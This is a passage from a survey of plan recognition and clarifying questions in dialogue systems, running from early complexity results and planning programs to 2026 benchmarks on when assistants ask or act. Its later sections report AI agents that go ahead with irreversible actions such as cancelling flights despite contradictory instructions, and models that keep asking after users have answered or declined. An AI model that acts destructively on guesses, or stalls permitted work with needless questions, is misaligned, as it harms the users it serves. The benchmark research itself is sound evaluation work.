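Banerjee and colleagues show that the difficulty depends heavily on how the plans are written down. If the library lists every possible sequence of actions separately, a program can recognize one agent's plans in polynomial time. This is consistent with Vilain's result because the list itself may be enormous. A recipe with ten steps that can come in any order becomes 3,628,800 sequences. With several agents who form and leave teams, the problem is NP-complete even with such a list.

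The number of plans also grows if the agent may be doing several things at once. Kautz's program handles this by considering all the ways of grouping the observations. Three observations can be grouped in five ways, and ten in 115,975. In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib measures difficulty in a related way, by the number of explanations that any complete method must consider. He identifies the properties of a plan library that make this number large.

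None of these results deals specifically with communication. In *Intentional communication* (2011), van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues analyzed the task of a hearer who sees a series of actions and has to find the most probable combination of *communicative* goals, which are what the speaker wants to convey. The speaker may also have *instrumental* goals. For example, a driver who signals to another that his lights are off is also trying to drive safely and stay on route.

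Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then looked for restrictions that would make it tractable:

| Restriction | Tractable for the hearer? |
|---|---|
| Few instrumental goals | No |
| Few communicative goals | No |
| One reading is very probable | No |
| Few communicative goals, and one reading is very probable | No |
| Few instrumental goals and few communicative goals | Yes |
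| Few instrumental goals, and one reading is very probable | Yes |

A very probable reading isn't enough to make plan inference easy to compute, because the hearer has to calculate its probability against every combination of instrumental goals the speaker might have. Three possible goals make eight combinations, and twenty make more than a million. If the speaker is only communicating, there are no instrumental goals to consider, and either a clear signal or a small number of communicative goals makes the computation manageable.

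Speakers have a harder task in this model, because they must find actions that achieve their other goals and also lead the hearer to the right conclusion. Even when there are few goals of both kinds, this is tractable only if the series of actions is also short.

### Hard problems with easy cases

An NP-hardness proof concerns a problem's full range of inputs. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* illustrates this with the traveling salesperson, who must visit every city on a list without exceeding a maximum distance. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle, and fairly easy if most of them do.

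Ordinary conversations may be easy cases of plan inference, even though the general problem is hard. The clerk at an information booth has two likely goals to consider, and the passenger usually wants to convey only one thing. The theorems don't show that inferring the passenger's goal is hard in this case, and the speed with which people answer suggests that it isn't.

They do show that a theory is incomplete if it explains that speed by unrestricted inference. Bylander argues that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, though he accepts that heuristics can solve most cases of a hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues treat the restrictions in their table as testable predictions, which experimenters could check by, for instance, giving speakers more instrumental goals to pursue while they communicate. They also conjecture that accepting a nearly correct answer would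 not make the unrestricted problem tractable.

### Agents who believe too much

In the standard logic of belief, if A believes P and believes that P implies Q, then A believes Q, and so on through any number of steps. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Under this logic, a passenger who had memorized the timetable would already know the fastest route to Halifax with two changes. Real passengers ask because working out the answer takes effort, but a clerk who reasoned with this logic would have to find some other purpose for the question.

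No program can fully simulate such a passenger either, because when a logic includes quantifiers such as ∃, no method can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others. Programs drew a limited number of conclusions and stopped, which probably made their simulated agents more realistic. But the logic no longer described what the program would infer. In 1984, Hector Levesque proposed a logic that separated the beliefs an agent holds from those that only follow from them.

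### Living with ambiguity

Program designers limited the search in several ways. UC went straight from "Do you know how to …?" to the question's usual purpose. Litman's program stopped when it found several equally good readings and waited for the next remark. Raskutti and Zukerman objected in *Goal Inference in Information-seeking Environments* that Litman and Allen's method kept only its preferred option, which might suit the latest remark but not the conversation as a whole.

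Their own system also keeps the less likely readings. In one of their examples, a customer at a Melbourne travel agency asks for a ticket to Sydney tomorrow and says she is going on to Hawaii on the 11 a.m. flight. She then adds, "By the way, I'll be leaving from Adelaide." A program that drew every possible inference from the first sentence would assume that she was leaving from Melbourne and would later have to retract that assumption.

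Raskutti and Zukerman deal with the opening remarks in three steps:

1. The system infers the possible actions behind each remark, preferring simple and general ones. "I want to go to Sydney" suggests a one-way trip by some unspecified means of transport.
2. It connects these with each reading of the conversation so far, calculates how probable each combination is, and drops any that fall below a threshold.
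3. Only after the last of the opening remarks does it fill in missing details from general knowledge, such as where the customer lives.

After the opening remarks, the program makes both kinds of inference as each new statement arrives. The threshold keeps the number of readings manageable, but the program may drop the right one just before the customer says something that would have confirmed it.

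Probabilities also correct a bias in Kautz's method. The *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) list two of the method's limitations: it favors explanations with few goals, and it doesn't use probabilities. That is why it identifies the person who gets a gun and goes to a bank as a robber. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic method could account for some plans being more common than others, but the designer still has to find out how common they are.

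### Explaining what was said

Some of the ambiguity in language has little to do with the speaker's plan. Hobbs, in *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, pointed out that a hearer has no direct access to that plan and has to form a belief about it from the utterance. To interpret "coin copier", she needs to know how coins and copiers might be related. Being told that the phrase means whatever the speaker intends doesn't help her, and it would usually mean the same thing if almost anyone else said it.

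Hobbs therefore treated interpretation partly as a search for the best explanation of why a statement would be true. For example, offices can't make telephone calls, so someone who hears "The Boston office called" assumes that a person who works for the office called. She also assumes that the office is in Boston. If she already knows of such an office and someone who works there, she only has to assume the call itself, which is the new information.

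The hearer can consider the purpose of an utterance before fully explaining its content, and Hobbs explicitly rejected the view that content must come first. In one example, an expert tells an apprentice to tighten a bolt with a ratchet wrench. She asks, "What's a ratchet wrench?" and he replies that it's between the wheel puller and the box wrenches. To use the wrench she has to know where it is, and to know where it is she has to know what it is. Hobbs shows that explaining the content of her question already leads to her goal of using the wrench. A fuller explanation of why she spoke includes this reasoning.

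Hobbs agreed that a hearer ultimately has to work out why the speaker said something, but he objected that a plan alone can't supply the meaning of the words. His own method prefers the explanation that has to assume the least. Kautz noted that systems of this kind had no general way of deciding how heavily to penalize each assumption.

### Labels and slots

Researchers also estimated the probabilities from recorded conversations. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues (2000), in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, used telephone conversations in which people had labeled each utterance with one of 42 dialogue acts, such as statement, question, agreement or apology. Their program learned which words and intonation go with each label, and which labels tend to follow one another. It chose the right label 71% of the time from written transcripts and 65%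 from automatic speech recognition, compared with 84% for people and 35% by chance.

This kind of labeling avoids the rapid growth shown in the earlier table. Ten utterances with 42 possible labels each allow about 17 quadrillion sequences. But in the simplest such model, each label depends only on the one before it, so a program can find the most probable sequence by checking 42 × 42 pairs of labels for each new utterance. The work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.

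The program gains this speed by inferring much less. For example, a clerk who recognizes "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" as a question but doesn't infer the speaker's plan has no reason to mention the gate.

Slot-filling systems avoid the search by fixing the goal in advance. GUS, a travel program from 1977, dealt only with return flights from Palo Alto. Raskutti and Zukerman (1993) observe in *Eliciting Additional Information during Cooperative Consultations* that it therefore had no need to infer the user's goal. It used a frame, a kind of form with a slot for each detail, and asked the user about the empty slots. A similar shortcut is available to systems limited to explicit commands, such as "Bring me the blue mug from the table." *Crossmodal Language Comprehension* explains that, to work out the speaker's intention, such a system only has to choose one of the machine's actions and identify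 the objects involved.

The voice assistants of the 2010s extended this approach to many tasks. They classified each request under an "intent," such as setting an alarm, and then filled its slots. In effect, the designer does the plan inference beforehand by deciding what people will want and which details matter. This works well for common requests and takes very little computation.

The Melbourne travel agency example shows what such a form can miss. From the customer's opening remarks, Raskutti and Zukerman's program RADAR infers that she also needs to get from Melbourne to Adelaide and from Hawaii back to Melbourne, because people generally leave from home and return there. She has mentioned neither trip, and a form for a single flight has no fields for them. The inference can be unnecessary, though. In the version of the conversation with a human agent, the agent asks about the ticket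 to Adelaide, but the customer has already arranged it.

The four approaches handle the question about Windsor differently:

| Approach | What the system works out | Why it might mention the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan inference | The passenger wants to board the train, and knows the time but not the gate | She needs the gate to board |
| Dialogue act labeling | The utterance is a question | No reason |
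| Slot-filling | Train information; destination Windsor; time 3:15 | The designer included the gate in the reply |
| Language model | No separate record of a plan is required | Its training makes that a likely or highly rated reply |

Language models removed the need to list the intents. They learn from large amounts of text, and further training adjusts their replies toward those that people or automatic checks rate highly. They can respond to indirect requests and unexpected goals without anyone writing operators for actions such as boarding a train. The complexity results still apply to them, since van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on how a brain or machine does the computation. If a model answers quickly, it must be relying on regularities in what people usually mean, and it may fail when those regularities don't hold.

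### The case for explicit plans

Philip Cohen, who wrote OSCAR, argued in *Foundations of Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) that slot-filling was too limited a basis for dialogue. If a system asks what time to reserve a table, the user should be able to answer "the earliest time available." That answer gives a condition rather than a value to copy into a slot, so the system must find out which time meets it. Cohen wanted systems to represent such conditions in logic, together with the beliefs and intentions of everyone involved.

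The restaurant example is a strong objection to simple slot-filling, but it has little force against current language models, which can easily interpret the phrase and, with access to the bookings, look up the time. Cohen's argument is more persuasive about what a system keeps after understanding the request. A plan-based program can trace the gate in its answer to a particular step in the passenger's plan. If it also marks which parts of that plan are guesses, as Carberry recommended, it can reconsider those guesses when the passenger seems surprised. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

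Cohen and Lucian Galescu put this argument into practice in Eva, which they described in *A Planning-Based Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System* (2023). Eva infers a user's plan, looks for obstacles and plans its own speech acts, much as the programs of the 1970s did. It can explain why it said something by referring to the plan behind it. But someone still has to describe the actions and rules of each new subject, the work that kept UC's knowledge narrow.

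Hybrid systems can give part of that work to a language model. In *LLM+P* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate planning problems from English into a formal language descended from STRIPS. An ordinary planner then solved each problem, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. The combination found the best possible plan for most of the test problems, while GPT-4 alone usually failed to find a working plan. Because GPT-4 is an older model, the comparison is weak evidence of how well models in 2026 plan on their own.

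The planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem it receives. If the language model misidentifies what the person wants, the planner will produce a correct plan for the wrong goal.

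## When is it better to ask than to act on a guess?

To avoid planning for the wrong goal, an assistant can ask what the user wants. But questions take up people's time, and the answer may make no difference. Litman's rule was that a hearer whose turn it is should ask whenever several readings survive. Peter van Beek and Robin Cohen, in *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* (1991), proposed asking only when the surviving plans call for different replies. (Robin Cohen is not the Philip Cohen who wrote OSCAR.)

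Suppose a student asks an advice system whether she can switch to the other section of her numerical analysis course. She may want to avoid a dull professor or resolve a clash in her timetable. The system can answer without knowing which, because "Yes" is a good reply in both cases if the other section has room, and so is "No, there is no space available" if it is full.

### Grouping plans by their faults

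Van Beek and Cohen's procedure has four steps:

1. The system finds every plan in its library that fits the question, instead of choosing the likeliest one.
2. It checks each plan for faults. A precondition may fail, the timing may be impossible, or there may be a better way to reach the same goal.
3. If all the plans are faultless, it answers the question. If they all have the same fault, it answers and adds a warning.
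4. Otherwise, it groups the plans by fault and asks a yes/no question about the group it can describe most briefly. It repeats this until only one group is left.

When the student asks "Can I drop numerical analysis?", the system finds three plans:

| Reason for dropping the course | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| To avoid failing it | She is already failing, so she will still fail if she withdraws |
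| To avoid a dull professor | Switching sections would be better |
| To resolve a timetable clash | Switching sections would be better |

There are two kinds of fault, so the system asks, "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If she says yes, it tells her that she can drop the course but will still fail. If she says no, it tells her that she can drop the course but that switching sections would be a better way to avoid the professor or the clash. It doesn't ask which of those two she wants to avoid, because its advice is the same for both.

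The system asks about one general possibility at a time because open questions can produce useless answers. If a cook asks whether red wine goes with marinara sauce, and an expert knows that the guest is a vegetarian, the expert should ask "Are you making a meat dish?" rather than "What are you making?", which the cook could answer with "dinner." In an earlier version, *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Response Generation*, van Beek and Cohen also recommended asking a student which degree she is taking before asking whether a course is required. A student who is wrong about her degree requirements could answer the second question confidently and mislead the system.

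Carberry warned that a system that asks too many questions would seem "unintelligent, obtuse, and uncooperative." Van Beek and Cohen replied that guessing wrongly could be worse. To correct a wrong guess, users have to work out from the system's replies what plan it has attributed to them, and some won't notice the mistake.

Van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt (1993), in *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation*, reported a trial implementation in course advising. In a follow-up, Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek, in *A Framework for Soliciting Clarification from Users During Plan Recognition*, tried to shorten the exchange by choosing the question for which a "no" would leave the fewest groups. In one example, a science student asks about Calculus 102. Seventeen degree plans fit, with eight different faults:

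| Question | Student's answer | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | 8 |
| Will you concentrate on biological sciences? | No | 5 |
| On mathematical sciences? | Yes | 3 |
| Do you intend to enter the statistics department? | No | 1 |

Four plans are still possible, but they all call for the same advice, which is to take Calculus 104 instead.

Under these procedures, the system asks whenever its replies would differ, even if one of the plans is very unlikely or the difference matters little. If only one student in a thousand dropped courses to avoid failing, the system would still ask the other 999 about it. Robin Cohen's group let probabilities affect which question came first, but not whether to ask.

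### How sure is sure enough?

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), weighed the probability of each goal against the consequences of getting it wrong. His program LookOut examines each email a user opens and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. It can then wait, ask, or open the calendar with a draft appointment.

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, and let u be the value of each outcome. The expected values of acting and waiting are:

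EU(act) = p · u(act, G) + (1 − p) · u(act, not G)

EU(wait) = p · u(wait, G) + (1 − p) · u(wait, not G)

Setting these equal gives the threshold above which the program should act:

p\* = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

Suppose wanted help is worth 10, unwanted help is worth −30, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting is better than waiting when p is above 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If the program can also ask first, which lowers the value by 2, and helps only if the user says yes, asking is worth 10p − 2. The program should then wait when p is below 20%, ask when p is between 20% and about 93%, and act without asking when p is higher.

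The values depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and that waiting is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut starts with default values, but users can change them or set the two thresholds directly. The program is also designed to reduce the harm from wrong guesses. For instance, when it can't identify the day a message refers to, it may open the calendar at the right week.

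An assistant that has just received a request is in a different position, because the user certainly wants something. Suppose that acting rightly gains 10 points, acting wrongly loses 30, and asking a question loses 2 but settles the matter. Asking is then always worth 10 − 2 = 8 points. If p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, acting on it is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is more than 8 only when p is above 95%. If a mistake is easily undone and loses only 2 points, the threshold falls to about 83%.

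That second figure assumes that after a mistake the user never gets what she wanted. If she can correct the assistant at a further cost of 2, and it then acts rightly, even a wrong first attempt ends up worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The threshold falls again, to 50%:

| What happens after a mistake | Loss compared with acting rightly | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 30 and the user gets nothing | 40 | 95% |
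| It costs 2 and the user gets nothing | 12 | 83% |
| It costs 2, and a correction costing 2 puts it right | 4 | 50% |

In each row, the assistant should act on its guess if the probability of a mistake times the loss it would cause is less than the loss from asking the question.

### Information that matters and information that doesn't

A real request may have many interpretations, and a question may settle only some of them. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a standard idea from decision theory to this problem. The net value of a question q, with a cost of c, is:

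NetVoI(q) = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − c

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive net value. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the first two terms are equal and the question isn't worth asking. This is van Beek and Cohen's test with probabilities and penalties added.

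Usually an assistant can only estimate these values. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests assistants on optimization problems, for which a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

Many systems instead choose the question that should most reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The expected information gain from q is:

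IG(q) = H(goal) − expected H(goal after the answer)

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a passenger asks which gate the Montreal train leaves from, and the clerk can think of eight equally likely reasons for the journey. Asking why she is going would gain three bits of information, but the gate is the same whatever the reason. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone who asks about "the Windsor train" means the train *from* Windsor. Asking which train they mean gains less than half a bit, but the answer may change what the clerk says. With the values in the first row of the table, answering at once is worth 6 and asking first is worth 8.

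*CLAIM* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring how much the answers from several language models differ, rather than how uncertain the goal is. If every reading of a request leads to the same answer, there is no uncertainty to reduce. But the entropy of the answers doesn't reflect how much the differences matter.

Information gain can still be useful for training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle simulated retail and airline customers. They rewarded the model when a customer's answer increased the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal. The simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, so the model could not earn the reward with a general question like "Can you tell me more?"

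Averaged over five agents, the success rate on vague requests rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%. Unnecessary questions may hurt performance by filling the agent's record of the conversation with irrelevant details.

The gain was small partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded at 15.4% of tasks with the vague requests and only 18% with full ones. The training method also requires the customer's true goal, which is easy to supply in a simulation but not with real users.

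### Counting on the user to correct mistakes

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a method called REVOIR that takes later corrections into account. To decide whether to answer an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of the question and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores into probabilities.
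2. The model drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions.
3. For each interpretation, it simulates how the user would reply to each question and how the user would correct the draft answer.
4. It updates the probabilities after each simulated reply and estimates how good its next answer would be.
5. It asks the best question if V(ask) is greater than V(act), and otherwise gives the answer.

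The two values are:

V(ask) = expected [V(act) after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply]

V(act) = R + expected [R after a correction − cost of the correction]

R is the expected quality of an answer minus a penalty for the effort of reading it. If the conversation ends when the assistant answers, V(act) equals R. If the user can correct the assistant, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation.

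Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several remakes. Another language model played the user, and a judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. REVOIR treats messages as free up to a set length, so the researchers varied this limit. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

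| Method | Questions (no corrections) | Score (no corrections) | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Score (corrections allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information gain, short messages | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, long messages | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
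| Information gain, long messages | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Prompting the model to reason before acting | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

The methods that ask questions have similar scores, so REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions as before, while the information-gain version asked roughly the same number as before.

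In a second test, an agent had to prepare meals for simulated people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Much of its lead came from having seen examples of other people's preferences. Without them, it satisfied 49.5%.

An assistant can also deal with ambiguity by answering every likely reading. With some reasoning allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from several versions. With that model, answers like this scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. But the judge did not penalize length, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer the list. Overanswering can replace a question only when the assistant is giving information, since an agent can't book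 every flight a customer might have meant.

### Ask, relax or act

Sometimes the problem is that nothing can satisfy the request, and then learning more about the user's preferences won't help. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule that covers this case. Let P be what the assistant knows about the user's preferences and C the fixed constraints. Let Γ(p, C) be the set of acceptable actions if the complete preferences are p. The actions that are acceptable whatever the missing preferences turn out to be are:

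R = the intersection of Γ(p, C) over every p consistent with P

If some action is acceptable under every plan the user might have, the assistant should take it. If no single action suits all the plans, but each plan has an acceptable action, the assistant should ask the question that would determine which plan the user has. If no action meets the constraints, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. The same rule applies when the assistant is unsure which objective a group wants to pursue.

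Suppose a couple wants an apartment for at most $2,000 a month with a commute of at most 40 minutes, and hasn't said which matters more:

| Apartment A | Apartment B | Best if rent matters more | Best if commute matters more | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600, 20 min | $1,900, 30 min | A | A | Choose A |
| $1,600, 35 min | $1,900, 20 min | A | B | Ask which matters more |
| $2,100, 35 min | $1,900, 50 min | Neither qualifies | Neither qualifies | Propose changing a limit |

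Li and colleagues tested the rule on 4,320 problems about apartments, meetings, dividing up objects and matching people. Each pair of problems had the same kind of uncertainty, but the model should act in only one of them. GPT-6 Astra made the right choice 92.6% of the time and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. Almost all its errors were failures to act when it had enough information.

On half of these problems, the researchers also tried a prompt that specified the form of the answer and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, perhaps because writing out these cases is close to applying the rule directly.

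Like van Beek and Cohen's procedure, this rule uses no probabilities and ignores the downsides of asking. It also assumes that only one thing is uncertain at a time. It doesn't specify what to do first if the couple's limits can't all be met and the best change depends on whether they care more about rent or commuting.

### What the formulas leave out

All the thresholds depend on the assistant's confidence being accurate. Suppose an assistant is 96% sure of its interpretations but is right only 85% of the time. In the example where a mistake loses 30, it will act without asking and gain 4 on average, when asking would gain 8. If a mistake loses only 2, the same overconfidence does no harm, because acting is still slightly better than asking at 85%. REVOIR's probabilities come from a language model's ratings out of ten, which may not match how often each interpretation is right.

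The formulas also don't allow for an interpretation that the assistant hasn't considered. If all five of REVOIR's interpretations lead to the same answer, it will not ask, even if the user means a sixth. Robin Cohen's group acknowledged a similar gap in their system, which could not handle plans missing from its library. The clerk at Union Station needed an open question to learn that the person asking for track eleven wanted the employment office. Yes/no questions about trains would not have revealed this. An open question can therefore be worth the risk of a vague reply when the assistant has reason to doubt its list of interpretations.

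REVOIR also considers only one question at a time. If the answers to two questions would be useful together but neither alone would change what the assistant does, it asks neither.

Questions burden some users more than others. REVOIR measures this burden by the length of the messages, so ten short questions can count for no more than one long one. That may be reasonable for someone chatting with an assistant, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after five minutes to ask something trivial.

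Users may also be unable to answer a question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, contrasts "Can you provide more details?" with "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" Anyone can answer the first, but it gives the user little guidance. A typical user won't know the answer to the second, even though it may be exactly the information needed.

An answer can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives each question a fixed penalty and a fixed chance of a false answer. In the earlier example, where a mistake carries a penalty of 30, a 5% chance of a wrong answer reduces the value of asking from 8 to 6. The assistant should then act without asking when its confidence is above 90%, rather than 95%.

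Finally, a method that relies on corrections works only if users notice mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read some of the conversations and judge, in the user's place, whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, including several that conflicted with the question's intended meaning. Asking questions could make this worse, since *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer with unresolved problems.

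## How well do present AI assistants judge when to ask?

Whether an ordinary AI assistant asks a question depends mostly on habits it learned in training. It doesn't calculate the question's value before it replies. Researchers have tested these habits with users, usually simulated, who leave something out.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

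The model doesn't have to ask for any of this, because the user keeps supplying pieces of information whatever the model says. It only has to avoid settling on an answer too soon. A wrong early answer carries no penalty in itself, because a correct answer counts at any turn.

Fifteen models did six kinds of task, including writing code and summarizing documents. Their average score fell from 90% when they got the whole instruction at once to 65% when they got it in pieces over several turns. (The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which doesn't match these two figures.) Scores fell even in conversations of only two turns. The models often guessed the missing details, offered a full solution early, and then relied too heavily on it when new information arrived.

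According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*, the models' best-case performance fell by only about 16% in longer conversations, while the gap between their best and worst runs grew by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but they were much less consistent from one attempt to the next. Having an agent repeat the user's instructions made no meaningful difference.

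Those models are now old. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, two of them much newer:

| Model | Points lost (out of 100) when instructions came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 |

The newer models did only slightly better than GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's.

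Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own early guesses lowered their scores. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged," and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, this fixed 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the successes to fail. Averaged over all models and tasks, however, scores rose by less than 3 points, about a seventh of the average loss. The change helped a lot on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered scores on coding tasks, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping.

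They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm done by single replies, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and when they repeated 60 of the most influential ones, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

The simulated users may also make the problem look worse than it is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that they are passive and don't correct a model's false assumptions. A real user who saw a wrong assumption might say so, as the investor on the radio did when he mentioned his company pension. Laban and colleagues think their simulated users make the problem look smaller than it is, because they always reveal everything the model needs and stay on the subject.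 Access to documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persisted with every retrieval method it tested.

### Too few questions or too many?

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the choice between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report," each paired with a clarifying question. Each conversation continues in six versions with different kinds of reply from a simulated user, which makes 6,120 dialogues. The model should normally answer if the user replies precisely. It should also normally answer if the user refuses to explain and tells it to proceed, because another question would be pointless. If the reply is vague, contradictory, wrong or off the subject, the model should normally ask again.

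The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three of the six kinds of user:

| Model | Precise user (should answer) | Vague user (should ask) | User who refuses (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 82 | 41 |
| o3 | 56 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 85 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 37 | 73 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little, especially as a conversation goes on. The table supports this for the small Qwen model, which tends to answer regardless of what the user says. But most of Gemini's and Claude's errors in the table came from asking too much. Claude kept asking in nearly two-thirds of the cases where the user had just given a precise answer, and Gemini did so in 85% of the cases where the user had declined to say more. The decline over time is also uneven,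 since accuracy fell for all ten models between the first and second turns but rose again at the third for three of them, including Gemini and Claude.

Modelling the user, an old idea, may be part of the remedy. Luo and colleagues built a system that keeps a list of missing details and guesses which of the six kinds of user it is dealing with. With a small Llama model, correct choices rose from 71% to 88%. When they removed the guess about the user from a version built on Qwen, accuracy fell from 88% to 82%. The guess is a user model like the UNIX Consultant's, except that it describes how people answer rather than what they know. The study included no model from 2026.

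### Agents that should have stopped

An agent that can book, send and delete things may do damage before anyone notices that it guessed. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's own records give the year as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025.

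An agent scores only if it gets both tasks in the pair right, so one that always acts or always stops scores zero. Either refusing or asking for clarification counts as stopping. The test therefore measures restraint more broadly than the ability to ask, and the two kinds of pair closest to clarification are those where the request omits a detail or describes an action ambiguously:

| Model | All pairs (%) | Missing detail (%) | Ambiguous action (%) |
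|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 69.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.8 | 19.2 |

Gemini and Claude tied for first place among 17 models. Gemini acted correctly in 91% of the tasks where it should act and stopped in 65% of those where it should stop. Claude scored 77% and 79%, and was the only model that did better on the tasks where it should stop. The averages across all the models were 81% for acting and 59% for stopping.

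When a problem appeared only during the task and agents wrongly went on, they had already seen the problem in 74% of cases. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Pollack's consultant had to check whether the parts of a plan fitted together before helping with any of them, but these agents checked too late. They were also no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only required a report.

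The newest models tested in AgentAbstain date from the spring of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did well on the apartment and meeting problems in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, and nearly all its errors there were failures to act. Those problems were a different task, so the result doesn't show that newer agents have overcome the fault seen in AgentAbstain, which was acting when they shouldn't.

### How long a question stays useful

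A question that would save an hour's work at the start of a task may help little near the end. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the benefit declines. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information removed and gave the agent that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally required. The agent couldn't ask for it, so the results depend only on when it arrived.

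The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs.

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
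| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input data, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

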